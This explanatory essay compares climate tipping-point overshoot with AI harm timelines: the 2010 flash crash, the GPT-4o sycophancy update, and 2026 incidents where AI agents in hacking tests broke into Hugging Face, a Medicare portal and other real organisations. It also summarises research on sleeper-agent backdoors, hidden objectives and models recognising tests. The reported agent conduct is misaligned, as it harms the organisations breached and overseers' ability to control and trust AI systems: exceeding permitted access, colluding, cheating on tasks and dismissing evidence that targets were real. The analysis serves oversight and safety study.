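F is the amount of fresh water entering the North Atlantic, y is a rescaled measure of salinity, and the strength of the current is proportional to the expression in square brackets. Solving the equation for a steady current gives one threshold for collapse and another for recovery. The current starts at 9 million cubic metres a second, when F is about 1.10, and weakens to about 6 million as F rises to 1.30. Above 1.30, the only steady state is a collapsed current of about 2 million. The strong current returns only if F falls below 0.96, which is 26 per cent below the level that caused the collapse. This is also 13 per cent below the starting level, so returning F to that level would leave the current collapsed.

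Ritchie and colleagues used this model to compare two temporary overshoots of an assumed threshold at 4 °C of warming. In one run, the temperature peaked only 1 °C above the threshold but took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, and the current collapsed permanently. In the other, it peaked 2 °C above the threshold but settled at 1.5 °C after 1,150 years, and the current weakened severely and then recovered. The recovery began only after warming had fallen some way below 4 °C, so it would still have been unclear whether the current would recover when the world first returned below the threshold.

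### How long an exceedance can last

The mathematics behind this result comes from Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. The fold equation is enough to derive it. Suppose the warming rises above the threshold and falls again along a parabola:

p = R − b × t²

R is the peak exceedance, b sets how sharply the warming turns around, and t is the time before or after the peak. On the borderline between recovery and tipping, the ball moves at a constant speed c, so x = c × t. Putting this into the fold equation gives

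c = R − b × t² + c² × t²

This can hold at every moment only if c² = b and c = R, which means that b = R². The warming is above the threshold for as long as b × t² is less than R, a period of 2 × √(R/b) = 2/√R. For the borderline case, therefore,

peak exceedance × (time above the threshold)² = 4

Other systems obey the same rule with a different constant. Ritchie and colleagues write it as

d × R × t² ≤ 16

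with t now meaning the whole time above the threshold. The number d describes how strongly the system resists change close to the threshold. It is the square of the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances, divided by its remaining distance from the threshold. In the simple fold equation d is 4, which gives the same result as the derivation.

The tolerable peak above a threshold falls with the square of the time spent there, so halving the peak exceedance multiplies the tolerable time by only √2, or about 1.4. If a system could survive 100 years above its threshold with a peak exceedance of 1 °C, it could survive about 141 years with a peak of 0.5 °C and 200 years with a peak of 0.25 °C. If slower cooling doubles the time above the threshold, the peak can be only a quarter as far above it.

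The same study tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land warms faster than the ocean, which draws in moist wind. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the wind. If haze reflects too much sunlight, this feedback fails and the monsoon shuts down. In the model, the region now reflects 47 per cent of the sunlight, and the threshold is about 53 per cent. The monsoon survived about 30 years above the threshold when the peak was half a percentage point over it, but only about 15 years when the peak was two points over. Quadrupling the exceedance halved the time, as the rule predicts. For a peak about 2.7 points over, the formula gives 13.6 years, but the limit in the simulation was 12.7, so the rule begins to overestimate the time slightly as the exceedance grows.

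For climate targets, the 2021 study uses a version that needs no separate value of d:

(peak − threshold)/(threshold − final warming) < 16 × τ²/t²

Here τ is the time the system needs to recover from a small disturbance once warming has settled at its final level. Scientists can estimate it from past fluctuations. If 90 per cent of a deviation from normal remains after a year, τ is about 10 years. If warming then peaks as far above the threshold as its final level is below it, it can exceed the threshold for up to 4 × 10 = 40 years without tipping the system.

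The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The system has a single threshold of the fold type, and everything else in it settles quickly.
- The exceedance is small, and the warming changes slowly compared with the system's own response.
- The temperature rises and falls symmetrically, close to a parabola around its peak.
- Random disturbances are too weak to push the system out of its hollow.

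The real climate is unlikely to meet all of these conditions. Removing carbon dioxide is slower than emitting it, so temperatures would probably fall more slowly than they rose. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows that the boundary between recovery and tipping depends on the shape of the exceedance, even if its peak and duration stay the same. Weather and other random disturbances also make tipping more or less likely on either side of that boundary, instead of certain or impossible. Enough of them can tip a system that never crosses its threshold.

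One part of the climate can also push another over its threshold. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, adds to the fresh water in the North Atlantic that weakens the AMOC. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the theory to pairs of systems in which one influences the other but not the reverse. In such pairs, the pressure on the second system may keep growing after the global temperature has started to fall. A safe overshoot time calculated for each system alone can therefore be too long.

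### Windows of centuries and windows of years

Ritchie and colleagues compared four parts of the climate using a simple model of each. They took the thresholds from the middle of the ranges in a 2018 assessment by Will Steffen and co-authors. In each case the warming eventually settled at 1.5 °C.

| Part of the climate | Assumed threshold | How long the model tolerates exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cap, standing in for Greenland | 2 °C | Centuries: survives a 3 °C peak if warming settles within 400 years |
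| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 °C | Centuries: survives a 6 °C peak if warming settles within 1,200 years |
| Indian summer monsoon | 4 °C | Years to decades |
| Amazon rainforest | Above 3.5 °C | Years to decades |

The table's times for the ice cap and the AMOC run until the temperature settles at 1.5 °C, so they are longer than the time spent above the threshold.

Warming that destroys the ice cap can spare the forest, and vice versa. When warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle, the modelled ice cap was lost but the forest survived, because the temperature never reached the forest's threshold. When it peaked at 5 °C and settled within 120 years, the ice cap survived and the forest died. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that fast systems limit how high the temperature can safely peak, while slow systems limit where it can safely settle.

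Warm-water corals do not fit this division. A few months of unusually warm water can bleach and kill them, and bleaching is already widespread at today's level of warming. A reef therefore gains little from a fall in temperature that takes several decades, even if the same fall would save an ice sheet. The four models do not include corals, so the safe region they share is not safe for the climate as a whole.

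The long windows for ice and ocean currents are also less certain than the table suggests. The ice model tracks only the latitude of the ice edge, and the AMOC model represents the ocean as two boxes of water. The tolerable time is proportional to τ, so if the real AMOC responds twice as fast as the model, its window is half as long. The assessment's range for the AMOC's threshold is 3 to 5 °C, and at the lower end a 6 °C peak would exceed the threshold by 3 °C instead of 2 °C.

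For the ice sheets, the final temperature may matter more than the peak. A system can recover only if warming falls below its threshold and stays there. If Greenland's threshold is below 1.5 °C, a return to 1.5 °C would slow ice loss but not stop it. A 2025 paper by Chris Stokes and co-authors, which Bednar and colleagues cite, is titled *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*. If that is right, a world that stops cooling at 1.5 °C does not have the 400-year window in the table.

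Scientists disagreed about how the public would take the idea that a threshold can be exceeded safely. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, who co-wrote the study, said it showed that "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Steven Lade, who did not work on the study, worried that people could misread it as permission to wait for a century or more. The formula does not support waiting, because every further rise in the peak shortens the time available for cooling and increases the amount of cooling needed.

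### What reversal would require

To lower the global temperature by more than the slow natural decline, people would have to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, which is called *net-negative emissions*. They could do this by growing new forests or by using machines that capture the gas and store it underground.

Bednar and colleagues calculated how long this would have to last for both sea-level rise and permafrost emissions to stop growing. They compared the problem to stopping a heavy moving object. Where the object comes to rest depends on its position and speed when braking begins, and on how hard it brakes. The peak temperature sets the initial speed, and the rate of carbon removal sets the braking force. By contrast, returning to a temperature target depends much more on the total amount removed than on the rate.

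The most favourable of the four scenarios has every major technology available. The least favourable has both slow emission cuts and limited carbon removal, and the other two each have one of these problems.

| Scenario | Peak warming (median) | Net removal of carbon per year | Warming at which the damage stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies available | About 1.7 °C | About 5 billion tonnes | Slightly below 0.5 °C |
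| Slow cuts and limited removal | About 2.5 °C | About 2.5 billion tonnes | Slightly below 1.5 °C |

The less favourable scenario stops at a higher temperature because it allows more damage. The sea rises further before stopping, and more permafrost carbon escapes. In the two scenarios with a single problem, the damage stops growing at just under 1 °C.

In all four, net-negative emissions have to continue far beyond the 23rd century. Even within a single scenario, the date when they can end varies by at least two centuries. Bednar and colleagues describe these projections as plausible stories that become more speculative with time, so the order of magnitude is more credible than any particular date. They also aim only to stop the damage from growing. Reversing it would be slow or physically impossible on human timescales, and they doubt it would be worth the cost once people had built sea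 walls and moved their towns.

In *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) included uncertainty about the Earth's response in the calculation itself, whereas most climate strategies assume one expected response and check the risks afterwards. With the uncertainty included, the world typically had to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions a decade earlier, which could require up to twice the carbon price in the near term. It also had to plan for net-negative emissions that might last a century, as a precaution against long-term risks and not as a way to permit a higher peak. The two studies give different durations partly because Gasser and colleagues weigh costs and risks for a range of targets, while Bednar and colleagues require the growth of two very slow kinds of damage to stop.

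In September 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Limiting Overshoot*, which for the first time treated staying below 1.5 °C of warming as impossible rather than unlikely. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, wrote that the limit "must now be approached from above". According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the report expects warming to pass 1.5 °C within the next few years. It finds that warming must not exceed 1.8 °C for the world to return to 1.5 °C, and that a return this century becomes increasingly difficult beyond that point. PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says in report* notes that the present course leads to 2.6 °C by 2100. That is slightly above the peak in the least favourable of the four scenarios, all of which assume rapid progress that has yet to happen.

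Removing five billion tonnes of carbon a year means removing about 18 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. New removal methods are only beginning to operate at a scale of tens of millions of tonnes, according to 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Safe scale-up of CO₂ removal is needed to tackle hard-to-abate emissions*. They would have to grow several hundredfold to remove all of it, although forests could remove part. Forests need land that farmers also want, and fire can return their carbon to the air.

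Underground storage for carbon dioxide may also run out. According to Eos, UNEP warns that just keeping emissions of the gas at net zero could fill the estimated capacity of the world's sedimentary basins by 2200. The scenarios of Bednar and colleagues require further removal for more than a century after that. Unless surveys find more room or engineers develop other kinds of storage, the storage needed for reversal could run out before the sea stops rising.

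The carbon also has to stay stored. An article on the website Skeptical Science argues that only removal lasting for millennia can balance emissions from fossil fuels, because the warming from those emissions lasts so long. If a forest holds carbon for a century and then burns, later generations have to remove the same carbon again.

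## AI harms that follow within minutes or days

A fault in a popular AI system can reach millions of people on the day of release, so harm may follow within minutes or days. Ice sheets, by comparison, take centuries to respond fully to a decade of emissions.

### Why the harm lag is short

An AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. All its users rely on copies of the same weights, so a company that replaces them changes the model for everyone at once. In 2025, 500 million people a week used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit them all.

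Heavy use also shortens the wait for rare faults to cause harm:

average wait for the first harm = 1/(uses per hour × chance of harm per use)

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a certain kind of dangerous advice. A human adviser who sees ten clients every day would give it about once in 27 years. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week with an AI model, they have about 3 million an hour. The model then gives the dangerous advice about 30 times an hour, and the first case occurs after two minutes on average.

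Copies of an AI model share the same faults, so a question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, whereas human advisers make different mistakes and may catch one another's. The copies also go into use at about the same time. A carmaker that sells a new car over several years can find a weak brake in the first thousand and fix the rest, but a software update that reaches everyone within two days leaves little time to find a fault before it spreads.

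Software also acts faster than people can follow. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That averages about one action every 25 seconds over the five days.

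Most of these harms don't require anything physical to build up first. Carbon dioxide has to accumulate in the air before it warms the planet much, but software is already connected to the phones, bank accounts and servers it can affect. Some AI harms, such as faulty code, do accumulate, and people may not find them until months later.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules and were much simpler than today's AI, but they show how quickly automated systems can fail together. Staff from two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the crash.

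The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began when a trader used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion, according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the official summary. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that each minute the program sold 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If panic then doubled the volume to 20,000, it would sell 1,800, however far the price had fallen.

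In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the selling ran from 2:32 to 2:51 pm, according to the preliminary findings in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Between 2:40 and 3:00 investors traded $56 billion of shares, over 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 prices. But more than 20,000 trades were at prices over 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These extreme trades came 8 to 28 minutes after the selling began. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) cites Bloomberg data showing that US shares lost $862 billion in 20 minutes.

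Traders could see prices falling, but their information was getting worse. For more than five minutes from 2:44 pm, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities ran at least 5 to 20 seconds late, while its private feeds had an average delay of 0.008 seconds. Regulators took far longer to establish the cause, publishing preliminary findings after 12 days and their final report on 1 October, almost five months after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

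Containing the crash did not require that explanation. The futures exchange's computers automatically halted trading for a few seconds, buyers returned, and the main indices closed about 3 per cent down. After the market closed, the exchanges and Finra, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 therefore got it back, but one who had sold it for $17 did not, because that price was within the limit.

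### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. Users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Nobody recorded the first harmful conversation, but with so many users it probably took place within hours.

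By Sunday OpenAI's staff had recognised the problem. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and ended the episode after five days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, which can favour agreeable answers. It then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, so the fault looked like an improvement. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and trusted the favourable numbers. If it had acted on the testers' doubts, it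 would have caught the fault before release.

After the update's release, its wide reach helped expose the fault, because a fault that affects millions of people on the same weekend produces many complaints at once. A short harm lag can therefore also shorten the detection lag, but only if users recognise the fault. Many people enjoy flattery, so a milder version might have stayed in use much longer.

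### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. On 8 July 2026 the company launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work in isolation. About 1,200 made contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

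Shared weights make copies of a model more likely to have the same faults, but not every copy acts on them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved alike in many ways, and many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents in contact with one another did not join the attack, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some that refused to take part.

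The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took under 13 hours to go from a single foothold to administrator-level control in several groups of servers. Much of this happened over a weekend. They downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruders had reached its data. An alert on 19 July revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and connected that activity to the attack. The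 detection lag, including the time taken to find the cause, was nine days.

By then the attack had already subsided. Activity peaked on 11 July and fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. By 16 July Hugging Face had removed the intruders' access, replaced the affected passwords and keys, and rebuilt the compromised servers. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down the family of models mainly responsible, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

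OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to a similar test, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

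The length of the harm lag depends on which action it is counted from. The attack on Hugging Face began three days after the tests launched on 8 July, so the agents acted quickly once testing began. But agents had first left messages for one another during training, on 12 May, which gave OpenAI 60 days to notice the underlying problem before the attack.

The table counts all times from the start of each incident.

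| | Flash crash | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 May 2010, 2:32 pm | 24 April 2025 | 8 July 2026 |
| First harm | Extreme trades after 8 to 28 minutes | Probably within hours | 3 days |
| Detection | Price fall: minutes; official explanation: almost 5 months | 3 days | Intrusion: within 8 days; OpenAI's role: 12 days |
| Containment | Same day | Partial after 3 days, complete after 5 | Hugging Face's servers: within 8 days; OpenAI's models: 11 to 21 days |
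| What could not be undone | Losses on trades that still stood | Decisions that users had already acted on | The copying of private data |

In the flash crash and at Hugging Face, containment began before anyone understood the full cause. A trading halt works regardless of why prices are falling, and a company can replace stolen passwords without knowing who stole them. Responding before finding the cause saves time, but it may leave the cause in place. While Hugging Face was repairing its servers, OpenAI's agents were still active in OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a group of servers on 19 July.

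### Withdrawing a model and repairing the damage

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it had kept the previous version and ran both on servers it controlled. This central control let OpenAI spread the faulty update within two days and undo the change within about one. A company that has published a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies this way.

Withdrawing a model stops it from causing more harm, but its earlier effects may remain, and how far people can undo them depends on the kind of harm. The exchanges could cancel trades because they had a record of both sides and rules that allowed it. People can change exposed passwords, but nobody can prove that every copy of exposed private data is gone. A person who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may be able to get it back, but the harm can't be undone if someone stops taking an essential medicine on its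 advice and dies.

For a death or a leaked secret, the point of no return is the moment of the harm itself, so only prevention can save the first victim. A quick response can still protect others:

further cases = cases per hour × hours until containment

In the example of dangerous advice, a fault that causes 30 cases an hour produces 30 × 72 = 2,160 cases in three days. Containing it in one day would prevent 1,440 of them.

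### Whether slow adoption gives people more time

The three incidents were fast, but they were also limited. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, whose large effects will take decades to unfold because people and organisations have to adopt it first. In a talk based on their work, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides this process into four stages:

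- Researchers develop a method or capability, such as a model that can write text.
- Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor that uses AI.
- Early adopters try it, for example by making simple apps.
- People and organisations adapt to it and change how they work.

Narayanan points to a large gap between models and products, since tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. A model that passes a medical exam cannot treat patients until a hospital has bought a suitable product, tested it, settled who is liable for its errors and trained its staff. Buying more computer chips does not speed up these human steps, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work. Physical work also slows many dangerous uses. A person with instructions for a weapon still has to find the materials, build the weapon and make it work.

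According to the same review, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that new laws against catastrophic harm would be premature because they would probably target the wrong problems. This conclusion depends on how much of the delay comes before the harm and so leaves time to correct mistakes.

The flash crash fits their argument fairly well. Exchanges and investors spent years automating their trading before computers could cause such a crash. That slow adoption kept markets from becoming vulnerable sooner, but it did not slow the crash once the trader started the program on 6 May.

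ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and took almost two and a half years to reach 500 million weekly users. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users in two days because they were already using the product. Slow adoption therefore protects people much better from a new product than from a change to one they already use.

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case for the argument because nobody had to adopt anything. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face was vulnerable because its computers were connected to the internet, as most companies' computers are. The attack also needed no new physical work, because the computers and networks already existed.

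Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could reply that the damage stayed small and that Hugging Face recovered by ordinary means, such as replacing passwords and rebuilding servers. This is fair, since none of the three incidents came close to the irreversible loss of control that Bengio and colleagues feared. The incidents show that AI can cause some harm quickly, but not whether it could cause a catastrophe as quickly.

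The argument is most convincing for harms that require organisations to hand over important decisions, such as wrong diagnoses across a whole health system or the replacement of most office workers. It also applies to weapons that take laboratory work to build. It is much weaker for a bad update to a popular product or an attack on computers that are already online. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's wider thesis, accepts that adoption is slow in fields where safety is critical.

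Years of gradual adoption help only if a system's faults appear while few people depend on it. According to the official lessons from the flash crash, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), buyers became scarce so quickly because automated selling interacted with other trading programs. Tests of each program on its own could have missed this danger, because it arose only when many of them traded in the same market.

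## AI harms that stay hidden or build up slowly

The GPT-4o update and the attack on Hugging Face came to light within days. Other AI harms take months or years to surface, and which lag grows depends on the reason for the delay. If an AI system breaks into a computer and nobody checks the records, the harm has already happened but goes unnoticed, so the detection lag grows. A latent flaw does no damage until particular circumstances trigger it, so the harm lag grows. Harm can also build up in steps too small to distinguish from ordinary change. The detection lag can then run to years even if people are looking, and the response lag may grow too if the people who should respond are losing skill or influence in the meantime.

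### Breaches that nobody noticed

Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and got into the non-public part of the agency's Medicare statistics portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

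Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. The model got in between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September. Detection therefore took at most 54 days and disclosure at least another 29, for a total of 83 days. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

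Nobody knew about the breach until August, when OpenAI learned of it. The detection lag then ended and the response lag began, because Services Australia still did not know about the weakness and could not repair it. Better monitoring shortens the detection lag but not the response lag, which depends on how soon a company tells the people affected.

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, since false alarms waste an agency's time. But four weeks of checking did not settle the facts. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, but the statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A short early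 warning would have let repairs begin while OpenAI kept checking.

The warning was also slow to reach people after OpenAI sent it. The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

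OpenAI reported a later discovery much faster. In June its models had also accessed non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government website. OpenAI found this on 29 September and told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI took at least 91 days to detect the access, longer than for the Medicare portal, but disclosed it only two or three days after finding it.

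After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its records and found similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude was supposed to break into fictional targets on a closed network. A misconfiguration had left the network connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

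| Breach | Until the developer found it | From then until it contacted those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| New South Wales website (OpenAI) | 91 to 120 days | 2 to 3 days |
| Earliest of the three July disclosures (Anthropic) | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |

The ranges reflect events for which the companies gave a month but no day. In September 2026 Google confirmed an incident that had occurred during a test in May, three to five months earlier, but the confirmation date doesn't show how much of the delay was late detection and how much was late disclosure. Sometimes outsiders cannot calculate even the total delay. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that on 25 September OpenAI said its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users but declined to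 say when.

Identifying the cause of a harm can take much longer than noticing the harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed it, but Anthropic did not connect the package with its own test until the July review.

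In July Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it published a longer assessment, which said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own written reasoning. Anthropic now thought the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and it could not find a single root cause for this in Mythos 5's training. The detection lag had therefore ended in July for the breach but continued for the fault behind it.

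The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, since they cover only breaches that someone eventually found. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations its models hacked noticed the intrusions at the time (O'Neill and Ghaffary, *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The Australian government also missed the Medicare breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI security group Palisade Research, told Reuters he suspected that other leading companies had had incidents they missed or did not disclose (*Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks*, 2026).

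In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records but missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. In August it found a breach in that set, the fourth overall, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for six to eight months. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four breaches and nothing else as serious.

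### Flaws that lie dormant during tests

Unlike a breach, which leaves traces from the first day, a latent flaw in an AI model may leave none until it causes harm. Training adjusts a model's weights until the model behaves well in the situations the training covers, but many different rules can produce the same good behaviour there and different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a pupil who has learned to pick the longest answer will do well in any multiple-choice exam where the longest answer is right, and nobody could tell from his marks that he doesn't know the subject.

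Testers can therefore miss a flaw simply because it is rare. If it appears in a share p of conversations and they try n typical ones, then

chance of missing the flaw = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw is as rare as the dangerous advice in the earlier example, which appeared once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Running 300,000 tests would cut the chance of missing it to 5 per cent. But if the flaw depends on a circumstance that never arises in the tests, p is zero in those tests, and more tests of the same kind will not find it.

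In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) created flaws of this second type to see whether ordinary safety training would remove them. One set of models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted weaknesses if it gave 2024. Another behaved normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, and then produced hostile messages. The researchers applied the standard methods of the time, including training on examples of good behaviour and training against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

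The flaws survived safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. Training with provocative prompts nearly eliminated the hostile messages when the marker was absent, but the models still produced them close to 100 per cent of the time when it was present. The training had made the models better at distinguishing prompts with the marker from those without it. Anyone who tested them without the marker would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

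A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), was more encouraging. They trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, rather than its output, to recognise when a model was about to misbehave. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, the classifier ranked the first as more suspicious more than 99 per cent of the time. But the researchers cautioned that the way they had planted the flaws might have left an unusually clear internal signal.

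In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated graders used in training, including by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Four other teams, which did not know the aim, then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth could only converse with the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, but the result suggests that outsiders without access to a model's internals may miss a flaw that insiders can find.

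A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained models not to take covert actions such as lying to users or secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. In one experimental training run, the share of cases where this happened rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

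Recognising a test can change how a model behaves in it. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited its reasoning to treat the situation as a test, and more when they edited it to treat the situation as real. Some of the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent may therefore come from models that had become better at spotting tests. The figure of 20.6 per cent excludes any recognition that the models left out of their written reasoning. It also comes from a single run and is not an estimate for released products.

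In all of these experiments except the last, researchers planted the flaws themselves. Knowing what the flaws were let them count how often a method succeeded, but it also limits what they can conclude. The experiments show that a conditional flaw can survive safety training once a model has it, but not how often training produces one by accident. The teams in the auditing exercise knew there was something to find, whereas a company examining a new model before release doesn't know whether there is. An accidental flaw may also be less clearly defined than a planted one, with no single trigger or easily stated objective.

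Anthropic's assessment of its breaches is among the most useful work of 2026 on this problem because nobody had planted the flaws it examines. Anthropic calls these flaws biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing its task, and recklessness, in which it is willing to continue even if this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before, but its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything this severe. Those checks had never included a hacking exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real, and that could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

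Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the original run and changed the evidence it was given. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but it continued the attack unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

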